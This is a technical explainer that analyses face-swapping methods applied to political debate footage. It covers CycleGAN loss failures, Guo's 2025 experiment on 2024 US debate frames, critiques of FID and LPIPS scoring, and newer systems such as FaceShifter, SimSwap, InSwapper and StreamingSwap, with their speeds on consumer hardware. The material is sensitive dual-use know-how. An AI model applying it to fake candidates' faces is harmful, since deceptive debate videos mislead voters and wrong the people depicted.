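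In one training step, the program might draw a frame *a* in which candidate A frowns and a frame *b* in which candidate B laughs. *G* turns *a* into a picture of B, and *F* turns *b* into a picture of A. Each generator then translates the other's output back. If DiscB gives the fake B a score of 0.3 and DiscA gives the fake A a score of 0.4, the squared errors are 0.49 and 0.36, because the target for both is 1. If the return trips changed the pixels by an average of 0.05 and 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1, the cycle part is 10 × (0.05 + 0.07) = 1.2, and the total is 2.05. The program works backwards from this total and slightly adjusts the weights of *G* and *F*.

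Then the discriminators have their turn. DiscB should give *b* a 1 and the fake a 0. If it gives *b* a score of 0.8, its squared errors are 0.04 for the genuine picture and 0.09 for the fake, and the program adjusts its weights to reduce them. It does the same for DiscA and goes on to the next two frames. (The discriminators also practise on fakes from earlier steps, which stops training from going round in circles.)

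Zhu and colleagues tested each part of the loss separately by training networks to turn street photographs into label diagrams. They had the true diagrams but used them only for scoring. The network labelled 10% of the pixels correctly with the cycle loss alone, 53% with the adversarial loss alone, and 58% with both. The small gap between the last two scores is misleading because the network trained with the adversarial loss alone had collapsed and produced the same diagram for every photograph. Street scenes presumably look so alike that one fixed diagram gets half the pixels right. Pix2pix, which was trained on matched pairs, reached 85%.

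### A perfect score with the wrong expression

The loss can be perfect even when the swap is wrong. Suppose faces differ only in whose they are and whether the mouth is open or closed, and each candidate's mouth is open in half of the frames. One possible *G* changes the person and keeps the mouth as it was. Another changes the person but also closes open mouths and opens closed ones. Both produce open mouths in half of the frames, so both get the same loss.

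| Frame of A | Correct swap | Reversing swap | Reversing swap, translated back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth open | B, mouth open | B, mouth closed | A, mouth open |
| Mouth closed | B, mouth closed | B, mouth open | A, mouth closed |

The reversing swap passes both tests. Half of its pictures show B with an open mouth and half with a closed one, as in the genuine pictures of B, so DiscB can't do better than 0.5. Swapping back reverses the mouth a second time, so every frame comes back unchanged and the cycle loss is 0. The correct swap gets the same scores, so training doesn't favor either one, even though the reversing swap would show candidate B with closed lips whenever A is speaking.

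The problem gets worse if the two candidates behave differently. Suppose A's mouth is open in 70% of the frames and B's in 30%. The correct swap produces B with an open mouth 70% of the time, and DiscB can learn that this is too often. The reversing swap produces B with an open mouth exactly 30% of the time, so the loss now favours the wrong answer. In a real debate, one candidate may smile through the evening while the other scowls, and matching the two piles then puts some pressure on the network to turn smiles into scowls.

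Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, proved that the problem is general. It arises for any reversible reshuffling φ of the pictures of A that leaves every kind of picture as common as before, such as exchanging open and closed mouths. If *G* and *F* have a perfect score, so does a new pair of generators that applies φ before *G* and undoes it after *F*. *G* still produces each kind of picture as often as before, so the discriminators' scores do not change. On the return trip, *F* cancels *G* and the last step cancels φ, which restores the original picture.

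Such reshufflings nearly always exist. There is one whenever two pictures are equally common, as in the example with the mouths, or whenever a feature such as the lighting or the size of an object varies continuously.

A network won't necessarily learn a wrong answer just because one exists. To test whether it would, Moriakov and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits. The natural answer is to leave each digit unchanged, but the network learned to swap some of them, turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s. However, their generator compressed each picture into a small code, with no connections bypassing it, and they suspect that a network's design has a lot to do with whether such swaps happen.

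Zhu and colleagues' generators mostly change colours and textures and leave shapes alone, so keeping an open mouth open is probably easier for them than closing it. This helps somewhat to preserve expressions in a face swap, but it also makes the shape of a face harder to change. When Zhu and colleagues tried to turn dogs into cats, the network made only minimal changes to the dogs. It could have similar difficulty with two candidates whose face shapes are very different, even after alignment.

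Zhu and colleagues' results had milder versions of the mouth problem. Their network often turned Monet's daytime paintings into photographs of sunsets, and it sometimes swapped the tree and building labels.

The two-decoder autoencoder can also learn a reversed swap. Suppose the code is a single digit, and the encoder outputs 1 for A's open mouth but 0 for B's. Each decoder can still rebuild its own candidate perfectly, but the swap turns an open mouth into a closed one. To produce this error, the encoder has to distinguish the two faces and encode their mouths in opposite ways. Using one set of weights to encode both mouths the same way is simpler, so sharing the encoder makes a correct swap more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

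### Hidden detail in the return trip

A low cycle loss can also mislead in another way. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey in the map the network made from it, but when the network turned the map back into a photograph, the dots reappeared in the right places.

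The map contained the information in variations too faint to see. Chu and colleagues made them visible by increasing the contrast. They also found that randomly changing the map by about three brightness levels out of 256, or saving it as a compressed JPEG file, was enough to disrupt the reconstruction. Smoother changes, spread over neighbouring pixels, disrupted it much less. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in a fine pattern unrelated to the roads and buildings on the map.

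The loss rewards this. Many photographs fit the same map, so an ordinary map doesn't hold enough information to restore the original photograph. The cycle loss penalises the missing detail, and the discriminator penalises any detail that doesn't look like a map. The network can avoid both penalties by encoding the detail in a pattern too faint for the discriminator to detect.

A network can lose a face's expression and still restore the original picture on the return trip. In *Recycle-GAN*, Bansal, Ma and colleagues (2018) trained a CycleGAN to turn pictures of Donald Trump into pictures of Barack Obama. Different pictures of Trump produced pictures of Obama that looked almost the same, yet the return trip restored the original pictures of Trump. The pictures of Obama differed in a few pixels, too slightly for a viewer to notice. In another of their tests, on scenes from computer games, a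 CycleGAN learned a good translation early in training and then got worse as the cycle loss fell.

Swapping the faces back remains a popular check because there is little else to compare a swapped face with. *High-Fidelity Face Swapping with Style Blending* (2023) trains a network to restore the original faces after a second swap because there is no reliable right answer for the first. *RSGAN* also swaps twice, but to score its results. A good score on either test is weak evidence that the first swap produced the right expression, particularly if the network was trained to restore the originals.

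### Extra losses for faces

One remedy is to add losses that are computed on the swapped face itself. Guo added several to a CycleGAN for the 2024 debate frames, and they address different faults.

A landmark loss compares the positions of the eyes, lips and other landmarks before and after the swap:

landmark loss = ‖*L*(*G*(*a*)) − *L*(*a*)‖

*L* stands for the list of landmark coordinates in a picture, and Guo adds the same term for swaps in the other direction. If A's lower lip is 20 pixels below the upper one and the swapped face has a gap of 2 pixels, the error is 18, so the reversing swap no longer gets a perfect score. However, landmarks also depend on the proportions of a face. The loss penalises the network for giving B a longer chin than A, even if B has one, so it helps the network match A's expression but makes the swapped face look somewhat less like B.

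An identity loss is meant to keep the right person in the picture. It uses a separate face-recognition network, which turns each face into a list of numbers so that two pictures of the same person get similar lists. The loss is 1 minus the similarity between two lists, so a similarity of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.1. Mirsky and Lee explain that, unlike a comparison of pixels, this method doesn't need the two pictures to have the same pose.

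The identity loss, as Guo prints it, compares *G*(*a*) with *a*, which rewards the network for keeping the swapped face looking like candidate A. That makes sense for changing somebody's age or hair colour, but a face swap should compare *G*(*a*) with genuine pictures of B instead. Even then, the loss does not constrain the position of the mouth, because B is the same person whether the lips are open or closed.

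(Zhu and colleagues have an "identity mapping loss", which is something else. It gives *G* a picture that already shows the right kind of thing and penalises any change, ‖*G*(*b*) − *b*‖. They added it to stop the sunsets.)

Guo's patch-based loss divides the frame and the swapped face into small patches and compares them through the network's internal features. The patch at the mouth of the swapped face should resemble the mouth in the original frame more than it resembles the forehead or the chin. For one patch, the loss is

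patch loss = −log( *e*^(*s*/τ) / sum of *e*^(*s*′/τ) )

where *s* is the similarity between the two patches at the same place, the sum runs over the similarities *s*′ to every patch in the comparison, including the matching one, and τ controls how sharply the formula separates good matches from bad ones. With τ = 1, a similarity of 0.8 at the right place, and 0.2 and 0.1 at two wrong ones, the loss is about 0.72. If the first number falls to 0.3, the loss rises to about 1.0.

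This makes the network less likely to move or smear features. It may not prevent the network from swapping open and closed mouths, since a closed mouth can still look more like an open mouth than like a forehead.

Two more of Guo's additions have similar gaps. The first gives more weight to cycle-loss errors on the skin, eyes and lips, but the reversing swap has no cycle error to weight. The second pairs each picture with the most similar picture of the other candidate and treats that match as a rough right answer. It searches only the few pictures the program is handling at that moment, so the best match may be poor.

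Even one matched pair would help a lot. In the example with the mouths, a pair showing both candidates with open mouths would rule out the reversing swap. In *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) proved more generally that one matched pair determines the whole translation if, roughly, each input feature affects only a few output features. For pictures 128 pixels wide, they write that up to ten pairs usually give sensible results in practice. Two debate frames that nearly match might be enough, but the proof assumes an exact pair.

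Another approach is to sort the frames by whether the mouth is open. Once someone has labeled them, training can require open-mouthed frames of A to match open-mouthed frames of B, and treat the closed-mouthed frames separately. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) finds that flow matching, a newer way of training image generators, mismatches pictures as CycleGAN does, and applies this approach to it.

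### Using the order of the frames

A debate recording also preserves the order of the frames, which is lost when they are shuffled. Bansal and colleagues' system, Recycle-GAN, uses this order by adding a network called a predictor for each person, which learns from that person's genuine video to guess the next frame from the ones before. The predictor's loss is the squared difference between its guess and the real next frame. In their experiments, the predictor used the previous two frames.

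The return trip now goes through time as well. The system translates the recent frames of A into B, has B's predictor guess what comes next, translates that guess back into A, and compares it with the frame of A that really came next:

recycle loss = sum of ‖*a*ₜ₊₁ − *F*(*P*(*G*(*a*₁), …, *G*(*a*ₜ)))‖²

*P* is the predictor for B, and *a*ₜ is frame number *t* of A's video.

This can catch a reversed mouth, as long as open and closed mouths follow different patterns in time. Suppose both candidates keep their lips closed for long stretches while listening. The reversing swap turns A's long silence into a long stretch of B with an open mouth. Such stretches are rare in B's training video, so B's predictor outputs a mouth that soon closes. Translated back, this shows A about to speak while the real A is still listening, which raises the loss. If mouths opened and closed at regular intervals,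 the reversed video would look just as natural and the loss wouldn't help. The extra step probably also makes it harder for the network to hide detail for the translation back, since a faint pattern has to survive the prediction.

Bansal and colleagues showed 15 people videos from both systems, mainly of faces and flowers. The viewers took 28.3% of the Recycle-GAN videos for real, against 7.3% of the CycleGAN ones. Comparing the two side by side, they found Recycle-GAN more natural 76% of the time and CycleGAN 8%, and were otherwise undecided. The group was small, and the viewers still weren't fooled by most of the Recycle-GAN videos. In a test on computer-game scenes, where the correct labels were known, the share of correctly labelled pixels rose from 35.5% to 56.0%.

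Bansal and colleagues' examples included turning John Oliver into Stephen Colbert and Obama into Trump. They wanted the result to move in the second person's own style, with Trump's characteristic mouth shape, for example, and they criticised CycleGAN for tying the output too closely to the input. Their aim differs somewhat from a face swap in a debate, where the output should stay close to the input because the new face has to fit the original head and keep its expression.

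Even with the order of the frames, a network can't learn an expression that is missing from the footage. In one of Bansal and colleagues' tests, an origami bird copied the movements of a real one. When the real bird flew out of the picture, the origami bird left too, but it later reappeared in the empty sky because the network had never trained on an origami picture without a bird.

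## What did the experiment on 2024 US debate footage achieve?

Guo's 2025 experiment applied CycleGAN, with several extra losses, to footage of a real debate. The altered faces were sharper than an autoencoder's, and a single consumer graphics card could produce them slightly faster than the video plays. The evidence that they were good face swaps is much weaker, partly because of what the scores measure and partly because some of the paper's claims contradict each other.

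Guo used about 1,000 debate frames along with other face data. The pictures were 256 by 256 pixels, a sixteenth as many pixels as in the faces that Naruniec and colleagues made for film work. A face would therefore look soft when the software enlarged it to fill the screen in a high-definition close-up.

### Steadier training

CycleGAN's basic losses can fail to preserve expression and identity, so Guo added the landmark, identity, patch-based and weighted cycle losses. Guo also preserves the general structure of the face with a perceptual loss, which compares two pictures by how an image-recognition network responds to them. A step Guo calls attribute mapping is meant to carry over smiles and frowns.

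Spectral normalization, by contrast, keeps the discriminator from destabilizing training. If the discriminator scores every fake at about 0.01, good or bad, the generator learns almost nothing about how to improve. With other images, a tiny change might move the score from 0.01 to 0.99, and the generator's weights would change far too much in one step.

Takeru Miyato and colleagues proposed spectral normalization in 2018 to limit how abruptly the score can change. Each layer of the discriminator multiplies the numbers it receives by a grid of weights, *W*. The grid enlarges some inputs more than others, and the largest enlargement is called its spectral norm:

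σ(*W*) = largest possible value of ‖*W h*‖ / ‖*h*‖

Here *h* is any list of input numbers that aren't all zero, and the double bars measure the overall size of a list. The method divides every weight in the grid by this value:

*W*′ = *W* / σ(*W*)

For example, a layer might multiply a difference in the teeth by 5 and a difference in skin tone by 0.5. If 5 is the layer's largest factor, dividing by it changes the two factors to 1 and 0.1. No layer can then enlarge a difference between two pictures, and the usual steps between layers don't either, so two nearly identical faces always get similar scores.

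When Guo left out spectral normalization, the discriminator's loss fluctuated more, training took longer and the textures were noisier. The generator also sometimes collapsed, producing only a few different pictures.

Guo also trains the generator and the discriminator at different speeds. This idea comes from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, who proved that such training settles at a point where neither network can improve through a small change of its own. (The proof rests on assumptions that exclude one of the most common types of network unit, so it is a reason to try the method and no guarantee that it will work.)

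### Two ways to score a picture

Heusel and colleagues' paper also introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which has become a standard score for generated pictures. It compares a whole collection of generated pictures with a collection of genuine ones. A network called Inception, trained to recognise a thousand kinds of object in photographs, turns each picture into a list of 2,048 numbers. For each collection, the software calculates the average list, *m*, and a table *C* that records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. With a small *w* marking the genuine pictures, the formula is

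FID = ‖*m* − *m*_w‖² + Tr(*C* + *C*_w − 2(*C C*_w)^½)

Tr is the sum of the numbers on the table's diagonal. If each picture had only one number instead of 2,048, the formula would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the spreads. If the genuine pictures have an average of 4 and a spread of 3, and the fakes have an average of 6 and a spread of 1, the FID is 2² + 2² = 8. A lower FID is better, and 0 means the averages and spreads match exactly. A generator that made the same portrait every time would have a spread of 0, so its FID would be 3² = 9 even if its average matched that of the genuine pictures.

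The other score, Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), compares two individual pictures. Both go through an image-recognition network, and the software records how strongly the network's units respond at each position in several layers. *AEROBLADE* (2024), a paper on detecting generated images, mainly uses five layers of a network called VGG16. In symbols,

LPIPS = sum over layers of the average over positions of ‖*w* × (*y* − *y*₀)‖²

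where *y* and *y*₀ are the two pictures' responses and *w* is a set of weights that gives some responses more influence than others. Identical pictures score 0.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) developed LPIPS using 484,000 human judgements. People saw a small piece of a picture with two distorted versions of it and chose the version closer to the original. The network's responses predicted their choices much better than older measures did. Zhang and colleagues point out that blurring a picture changes its pixels only a little but looks like a large change to a person, so LPIPS suits the soft faces that autoencoders produce. However, the pieces were only 64 pixels wide and people spent about three seconds on each choice, so the score reflects sharpness and texture much more than whose face it is.

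### Guo's results

| Method | Training pictures | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Unmatched | 52.4 | 0.233 |
| Pix2pix | Matched pairs | 28.9 | 0.165 |
| Guo's CycleGAN | Unmatched | 32.7 | 0.182 |

CycleGAN's FID is 38% lower than the autoencoder's, and its LPIPS is 22% lower. This fits Guo's description of the autoencoder's faces as too smooth, without the folds between nose and mouth or clear eyebrow edges, and of CycleGAN's as keeping details such as pores and lip shape. The improvement in sharpness is the paper's best-supported result, though the LPIPS gap may overstate it somewhat, because a perceptual loss trains the network on something very close to what LPIPS measures.

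Guo also writes that CycleGAN consistently had the lowest FID and LPIPS, but pix2pix scored lower on both. In the abstract, Guo claims only that CycleGAN did better than autoencoders and came close to pix2pix, and the figures support this.

Even the comparison with pix2pix is weak, because Guo scored pix2pix on a different test set, made up of selected matched pairs. Pix2pix produces sharp pictures when the two faces are well aligned, but Guo found ghosting and distortion when their poses differed, so its better scores may come partly from easier pictures.

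FID depends heavily on the test pictures. *Generation Models*, a documentation page for image-editing software, lists the official CycleGAN's FID as about 62 for turning horses into zebras and about 139 for turning zebras into horses. The gap of 3.8 between two test sets in Guo's table therefore means very little. Readers also can't rank Guo's system by comparing its score of 32.7 with a score from another face-swapping paper. Li and colleagues describe evaluation across the field as "highly inconsistent", because researchers lack standard data and procedures.

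The number of pictures also matters. Heusel and colleagues generated 50,000 pictures for each score. The table *C* has about 2.1 million different entries, but 500 frames of one candidate provide only about a million numbers to estimate them from. *Rethinking FID* (2024) found that FID gives inconsistent results when the number of pictures changes and can contradict human ratings. Guo's additional face data could make the test larger, but including strangers' faces would make it less specific to the debate.

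Guo reports one FID score for each method, with no range from repeated training. *The FID Lottery* measured how much FID depends on chance, using several hundred image generators of a newer type. Retraining the same design from a different random start changed the score about three times as much as generating new images from a trained network, but scores still typically varied by only 1 to 2%. If Guo's networks were similarly consistent, chance couldn't explain a 20-point lead over the autoencoder. However, GANs trained on so few frames may well vary more.

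Guo gives conflicting figures for training time. The text says the autoencoder needed nearly 400 epochs (passes through the training pictures) and CycleGAN about 200, which makes CycleGAN almost twice as fast. But a table in the same paper lists about 100 epochs for the autoencoder, which would make CycleGAN twice as slow. Epochs are also a poor measure of time here because CycleGAN has four networks to train. Guo compares the methods' loss curves too, but each method minimises a different loss, so a lower or smoother curve doesn't show that a method produces better pictures.

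### Good scores for a wrong swap

Guo lists identity similarity and landmark error among the measures and writes that CycleGAN had the highest identity similarity, but gives no figures for either measure. Those figures would be particularly useful because the identity loss rewards likeness to the face that a swap is supposed to remove.

If identity similarity also compares the result with the original frame, a network that changes nothing gets a perfect score. Its landmark error is also zero, because the eyes and lips haven't moved. LPIPS may have the same weakness. It measures the difference between two pictures, but a face swap has no correct picture to compare the result with. Comparing the result with the original frame would favor leaving the face unchanged. Comparing the original with a version that has been swapped and then swapped back would test only whether the network can reverse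 its own changes.

FID would detect the network that changes nothing, as long as the genuine pictures in the comparison all show the other candidate. But it can miss a wrong expression, because the swap that reverses open and closed mouths can still show each in the right proportion. Landmark error would detect this. A convincing test would report likeness to the new person, landmark error and FID for the same debate frames.

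It's also unclear what Guo tested. Guo recommends adding identity-preserving losses in future, but presents an identity loss as part of the current method. Guo also recommends masks that mark the parts of the face, but the weighted cycle loss must already depend on some way to locate the skin, eyes and lips. In the captions, Guo describes the autoencoder's example pictures as including face swapping, and CycleGAN's as "face manipulation", which can also mean altering a face without changing whose it is.

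Guo tried leaving out two of the additions, spectral normalization and attribute mapping. Leaving out spectral normalization caused problems, and without attribute mapping, subtle traits faded, though the overall structure of the face still carried over. These results give some reason to think that both additions help, but they don't show how much the landmark, identity and patch-based losses each contributed.

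### Fifty-four seconds for a one-minute clip

The network takes 29.8 milliseconds to process a frame. A one-minute clip at thirty frames a second has 1,800 frames, so it would take

1,800 × 0.0298 seconds = 53.6 seconds

At that rate, a ninety-minute debate would take about 80 minutes. These figures exclude training, finding and aligning the faces, matching the colours, blending the results into the frames and encoding the video. A live broadcast supplies a new frame every 33.3 milliseconds, which would leave only 3.5 milliseconds for all the other processing of each frame. The experiment therefore shows that the network is fast, but not that someone could swap faces during a live debate.

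### Still pictures of a moving event

Guo reports trouble with fast movement, as well as the failures on heads turned more than 60 degrees, heavily covered faces and harsh light. Parts of the background sometimes bled into the face, and flaws appeared along the edge of the hair. These faults might affect only a small share of the frames, since most of a debate is slow and well lit. But they would tend to appear when a candidate turns sharply to an opponent or throws up a hand, and people are likely to clip those moments.

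Guo didn't measure flicker. FID and LPIPS can't detect it because they score still pictures, and shuffling a video's frames would leave its FID unchanged. *X2Face* (2018), which presents a rival system for controlling a face with another person's movements, suggests flicker could be a problem. In its CycleGAN comparison, which used pictures of two people from several videos, the output sometimes jumped from the look of one video to that of another between frames. This should happen less with footage from a single debate, where the suit and lighting stay the same, but the other face data could bring back some of the variation.

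The experiment didn't deal with sound either, and it didn't test the videos on human viewers. The nearest evidence comes from a small test by Bansal and colleagues, in which viewers mistook few of CycleGAN's videos for real ones. That test used an older version without Guo's additions, and not all of the videos showed faces, so Guo's system could do considerably better. Guo didn't run detection software on the results either. A low FID can't replace that check, because FID relies on Inception, which was trained to recognise objects, while a detector can look for specific traces of editing, such as a difference in resolution between the face and the neck.

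### Earlier swaps with CycleGAN

The basic approach was already several years old. *Face Transfer with Generative Adversarial Network* (2017) used CycleGAN to generate one person's face with another's head pose and expression, frame by frame. It used two discriminators to judge the generated faces. The paper appeared about seven months after CycleGAN and came with a demonstration video.

A later project came closer to the debate experiment, using CycleGAN to swap faces in web videos of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Its developers trained the system on more than 1,000 pictures in total, about as many as Guo took from the debate. They judged it to be at least as good and as fast as other GAN methods. The system produced a video with the face changed, while Guo published still pictures. It took a few minutes, but this can't be compared with Guo's 54 seconds because it includes the whole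 process of turning one video into the other.

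## Which methods have overtaken unpaired translation?

CycleGAN and the two-decoder autoencoder need retraining for each pair of faces. The training typically takes thousands of pictures (Nirkin, Keller and Hassner, 2019, *FSGAN*). Korshunova and colleagues' early system had the same limit, needing one network for Nicolas Cage and another for Taylor Swift (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2019, *FaceShifter*).

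In research, newer methods have largely replaced unpaired translation. They learn to swap faces by training on thousands of other people's faces, and then need only one picture of the source face. People who want to fake a candidate's words can also use lip-sync or fully generated video, which don't involve a second person's face.

### One network for every face

FSGAN was an early system that could swap two people's faces without being trained on either of them. One network redraws the source face with the target's pose and expression, using facial landmarks as a guide. Another fills in whatever the source picture didn't show, such as a cheek behind hair, and a third blends the face into the target frame.

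Turning a head a long way in one go can fail, so FSGAN does it in small steps. If it has several pictures of the source face, it starts from the ones closest to the angle it needs. The software arranges the pictures on a plane by head angle, finds three that form a triangle around the target's angle, and mixes the three results:

result = λ₁ × face₁ + λ₂ × face₂ + λ₃ × face₃

The weights λ sum to 1, and pictures with angles closer to the target's get more weight. Nirkin and colleagues illustrate this with views of Donald Trump. A long debate still helps this method by supplying many angles, but nobody has to train a network on the footage.

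### From a face to an identity vector

FaceShifter and SimSwap use a different mechanism, which became the standard one. They pass the source picture through a face-recognition network, like the one in the identity loss for CycleGAN, and take the list of numbers it produces just before its final output. This list, the *identity vector*, encodes whose face it is but little about the smile or the lighting.

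A second network, the attribute encoder, processes the frame from the target video. FaceShifter's version represents the frame as eight grids of numbers, from coarse to fine, rather than as a single list, so information about an open mouth stays at the mouth's position in the frame.

The generator then builds a new face from the grids and the vector. SimSwap feeds in the identity by resetting the strength of each feature inside the generator, again and again as the picture takes shape:

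*h*′ = γ × (*h* − μ)/σ + β

Here *h* is a feature's response at one point in the picture, and μ and σ are the average and spread of that feature's responses. The network calculates γ and β from the identity vector. Suppose a feature has an average of 3 and a spread of 2. A response of 5 becomes (5 − 3)/2 = 1, and if γ = 0.5 and β = 4, the new response is 0.5 × 1 + 4 = 4.5. The pattern across the face stays the same, but its overall level and contrast now depend on the source person.

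FaceShifter makes one such adjustment from the identity vector and another from the attribute grids, then mixes them with a mask *M* that the network learns for itself:

output = (1 − *M*) × attribute version + *M* × identity version

*M* is meant to be high where people differ most, such as the eyes, mouth and outline of the face, and low where the target frame should show through.

*SimSwap* (2021; first conference appearance 2020) presents this kind of identity injection as the step that lets a network work on more than one particular pair of people. *NullSwap* (2025), a paper on protecting photographs from face swapping, calls SimSwap a milestone and says later methods followed the same procedure with improvements.

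A swap between two different people still has no correct image to train against. But when the same photograph is both source and target, the correct output is that photograph. FaceShifter compares pixels only in this case. For two different people, it uses an identity loss, a discriminator, and an attribute loss that compares the target frame's feature grids with those of the result.

This should make the reversed mouth, which CycleGAN's losses couldn't rule out, much less likely. Given a photograph of an open mouth, the network has to return one with the mouth open. A network could still get the mouth right when the two faces match and reverse it when they don't, but the attribute loss would penalise that too, if the grids record the mouth properly.

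In *Facke*, Jiang and Dong (2022) rebuilt SimSwap and found that the recognition network's identity vectors for different photographs of one person weren't close enough together. They tried training on two different pictures of the same person instead of using one picture twice, but the identity score they reported got slightly worse.

FaceShifter can also restore hands and hair in front of the face. It uses the target picture as both source and target. If a strand of hair disappears from the result, the difference between the two pictures shows where the strand was, and another network uses that difference to restore it. The same method might recover a podium microphone in front of a candidate's chin.

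### Scores on interview footage

*Preserving Source Video Realism* compares old and new methods on FaceForensics++, a standard test collection of mainly interviews and livestreams. It is probably one of the closest matches to debate footage among commonly used collections. LivingSwap is the paper's own system.

| Method | Needs training for each pair? | Identity (higher is better) | Pose error | Expression error | FVD |
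|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes (the original autoencoder method) | Yes | 0.432 | 4.66 | 2.94 | 47.5 |
| FaceShifter | No | 0.485 | 2.70 | 2.45 | 18.7 |
| SimSwap | No | 0.562 | 2.98 | 2.67 | 34.0 |
| InSwapper | No | 0.636 | 2.46 | 2.54 | 20.6 |
| LivingSwap | No | 0.592 | 2.34 | 2.47 | 19.3 |

Identity is the similarity between the vectors of the swapped face and the source face, where 1 is a perfect match. Pose and expression errors measure how far the pose and expression in the result differ from those in the target video. FVD, or Fréchet Video Distance, applies the idea behind FID to whole clips, so it can reflect unnatural movement as well as poor image quality. Lower FVD is better.

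The autoencoder came last of these five methods on every measure, although it was the only one trained on the people in the video. The comparison didn't include CycleGAN, and the 2025 debate experiment reported no comparable figures for identity or pose, so the evidence against CycleGAN is indirect.

InSwapper is widely used and needs only one photograph of the face to be inserted. Its developers haven't published its design. It processes each frame separately, so the video can flicker even when single frames score well.

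### Building a face out of noise

Diffusion models can generate many frames together. In training, the program adds random noise to a real picture in small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and a neural network learns to undo this. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and runs the network repeatedly, removing some of the noise each time.

The newest face-swap systems use a close relative called flow matching. It mixes a clean picture *x*₁ with noise *x*₀ in a proportion σ:

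*x* = (1 − σ) × *x*₁ + σ × *x*₀

The network receives the mixture and must predict the direction from noise to picture, *v* = *x*₁ − *x*₀. If one number in the clean picture is 0.8 and the matching noise value is −0.4, an equal mixture gives 0.2 and the correct *v* is 1.2. Adding half of 1.2 to 0.2 recovers the 0.8. When σ is close to 1, the network can predict only the rough layout, so the program moves a little way in the predicted direction and runs the network again. In practice, the program does all this on a compressed code of the video, much smaller than the pixels.

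For a face swap, the network also needs inputs that specify whose face to draw and its pose and expression. Many diffusion systems blank out the target's face and fill the hole using the source picture and measurements such as facial landmarks. The measurements never capture everything, so a candidate's slight smirk can get lost. Newer systems give the network the complete target video instead.

To keep the face steady, the network processes a group of frames at once and uses *attention across time*. For each small patch of the video, it calculates how relevant the patches in other frames are and takes more information from the more relevant ones. It can then use a mole on the cheek in one frame to help generate the same cheek in the next. *GaussianSwap* lists DynamicFace, VividFace and HiFiVFS as systems that work this way.

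Early diffusion swaps weren't very good likenesses. On FaceForensics++, DiffSwap and Face-Adapter scored only 0.261 and 0.247 for identity. Jiang and Dong also found that their diffusion method sometimes added glasses to people who weren't wearing any.

### Matched pairs after all

Developers of recent systems create the matched pairs that nobody could photograph. They take a genuine video of a person and use an existing tool to replace the face with a stranger's. Then they train the new network to reverse the swap, restoring the genuine video from the fake one and a photograph of the original person.

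The fake used as input may flicker and have bad edges, but the network doesn't learn to copy these faults because its training target is real footage. Unpaired translation was designed to work without matching targets, whereas this method supplies one for every frame.

Even when a model has a correct output to train against, the usual reconstruction loss barely changes with the identity of the face. *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested five swapped versions of each of 64 real videos, with faces that resembled the original person to different degrees. Identity similarity varied by more than 0.75 across the versions, while reconstruction error varied by less than 0.05. Slightly blurring the original video gave an error of about 0.15, as much as some obvious changes of person. Identity has little effect on the error because a swap preserves the pose,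 expression and lighting, which make up most of the picture.

StreamingSwap uses an identity loss during training. Without this loss, its identity score on short videos fell from 0.573 to 0.241.

### Keeping the face steady in 2025 and 2026

LivingSwap, from December 2025, anchors the face with *keyframes*. It uses InSwapper to swap the face in one frame out of every 79, and a person can retouch these frames. A diffusion model then fills in the frames between them. When the developers removed the keyframes and relied on the source photograph, the identity score fell from 0.536 to 0.281 on a set of 100 difficult videos.

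Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *DreamID-V*, noticed that likeness holds up in frontal views but drops when the head turns or moves quickly. They therefore give more weight in training to the parts of a video where likeness is poor. The weight is roughly 1 divided by the identity similarity, so a passage with a similarity of 0.4 gets twice the weight of one at 0.8.

Researchers tested DreamID-V on 200 pairs of videos and source pictures, including small faces, extreme angles and crowded scenes. It scored 0.659 for identity, against 0.616 for DreamID, an image-swapping model that works frame by frame. Its pose error was 2.45 against DreamID's 3.01, and its expression error was 2.43 against 2.93. Its identity variance across frames was half as large (0.0029 against 0.0058). The 19 volunteers who rated the results saw the biggest difference in video quality, which they scored at 4.15 out of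 5 for DreamID-V and 3.06 for DreamID.

Luo and colleagues' StreamingSwap, from October 2026, starts from DreamID-V's weights and makes it much faster. It generates only the area around the face, cuts the noise removal to four steps, and works through a video in short pieces, each starting from the last few finished frames. It also practises on its own output during training, because small errors in one piece would otherwise build up in the next. These are the results on 200 long videos:

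| System | Identity | Pose error | Expression error | FVD | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InSwapper | 0.723 | 6.70 | 2.58 | 147 | 28.6 |
| DreamID-V | 0.715 | 10.83 | 2.97 | 249 | 1.8 |
| StreamingSwap | 0.576 | 6.34 | 2.47 | 136 | 21.2 |

StreamingSwap stayed stable in videos of up to ten minutes on one consumer graphics card. It would take about 85 seconds to process a one-minute debate clip at thirty frames a second.

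InSwapper, an older system, still has the best identity score. Luo and colleagues argue that a face can score high and still look unrealistic, and they show examples. The score is also somewhat suspect because they used the same recognition network, ArcFace, to train StreamingSwap and to test it. Jiang and Dong used a different recognition network for one of their tests to avoid this problem. Guo and colleagues tested with three networks, and DreamID-V came first on all of them.

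Systems also tend to do best in tests run by their own developers. DreamID-V had one of the lowest (best) FVD scores in its developers' comparison, but did much worse than InSwapper in Luo and colleagues' test. Baliah and colleagues report leading results for VFace, which adapts an image-swapping model to video without retraining it, but it scored only 0.373 for identity in Luo and colleagues' test. These results could all be correct, since the test videos differ, but a ranking from one paper is weak evidence of how the systems would handle a debate.

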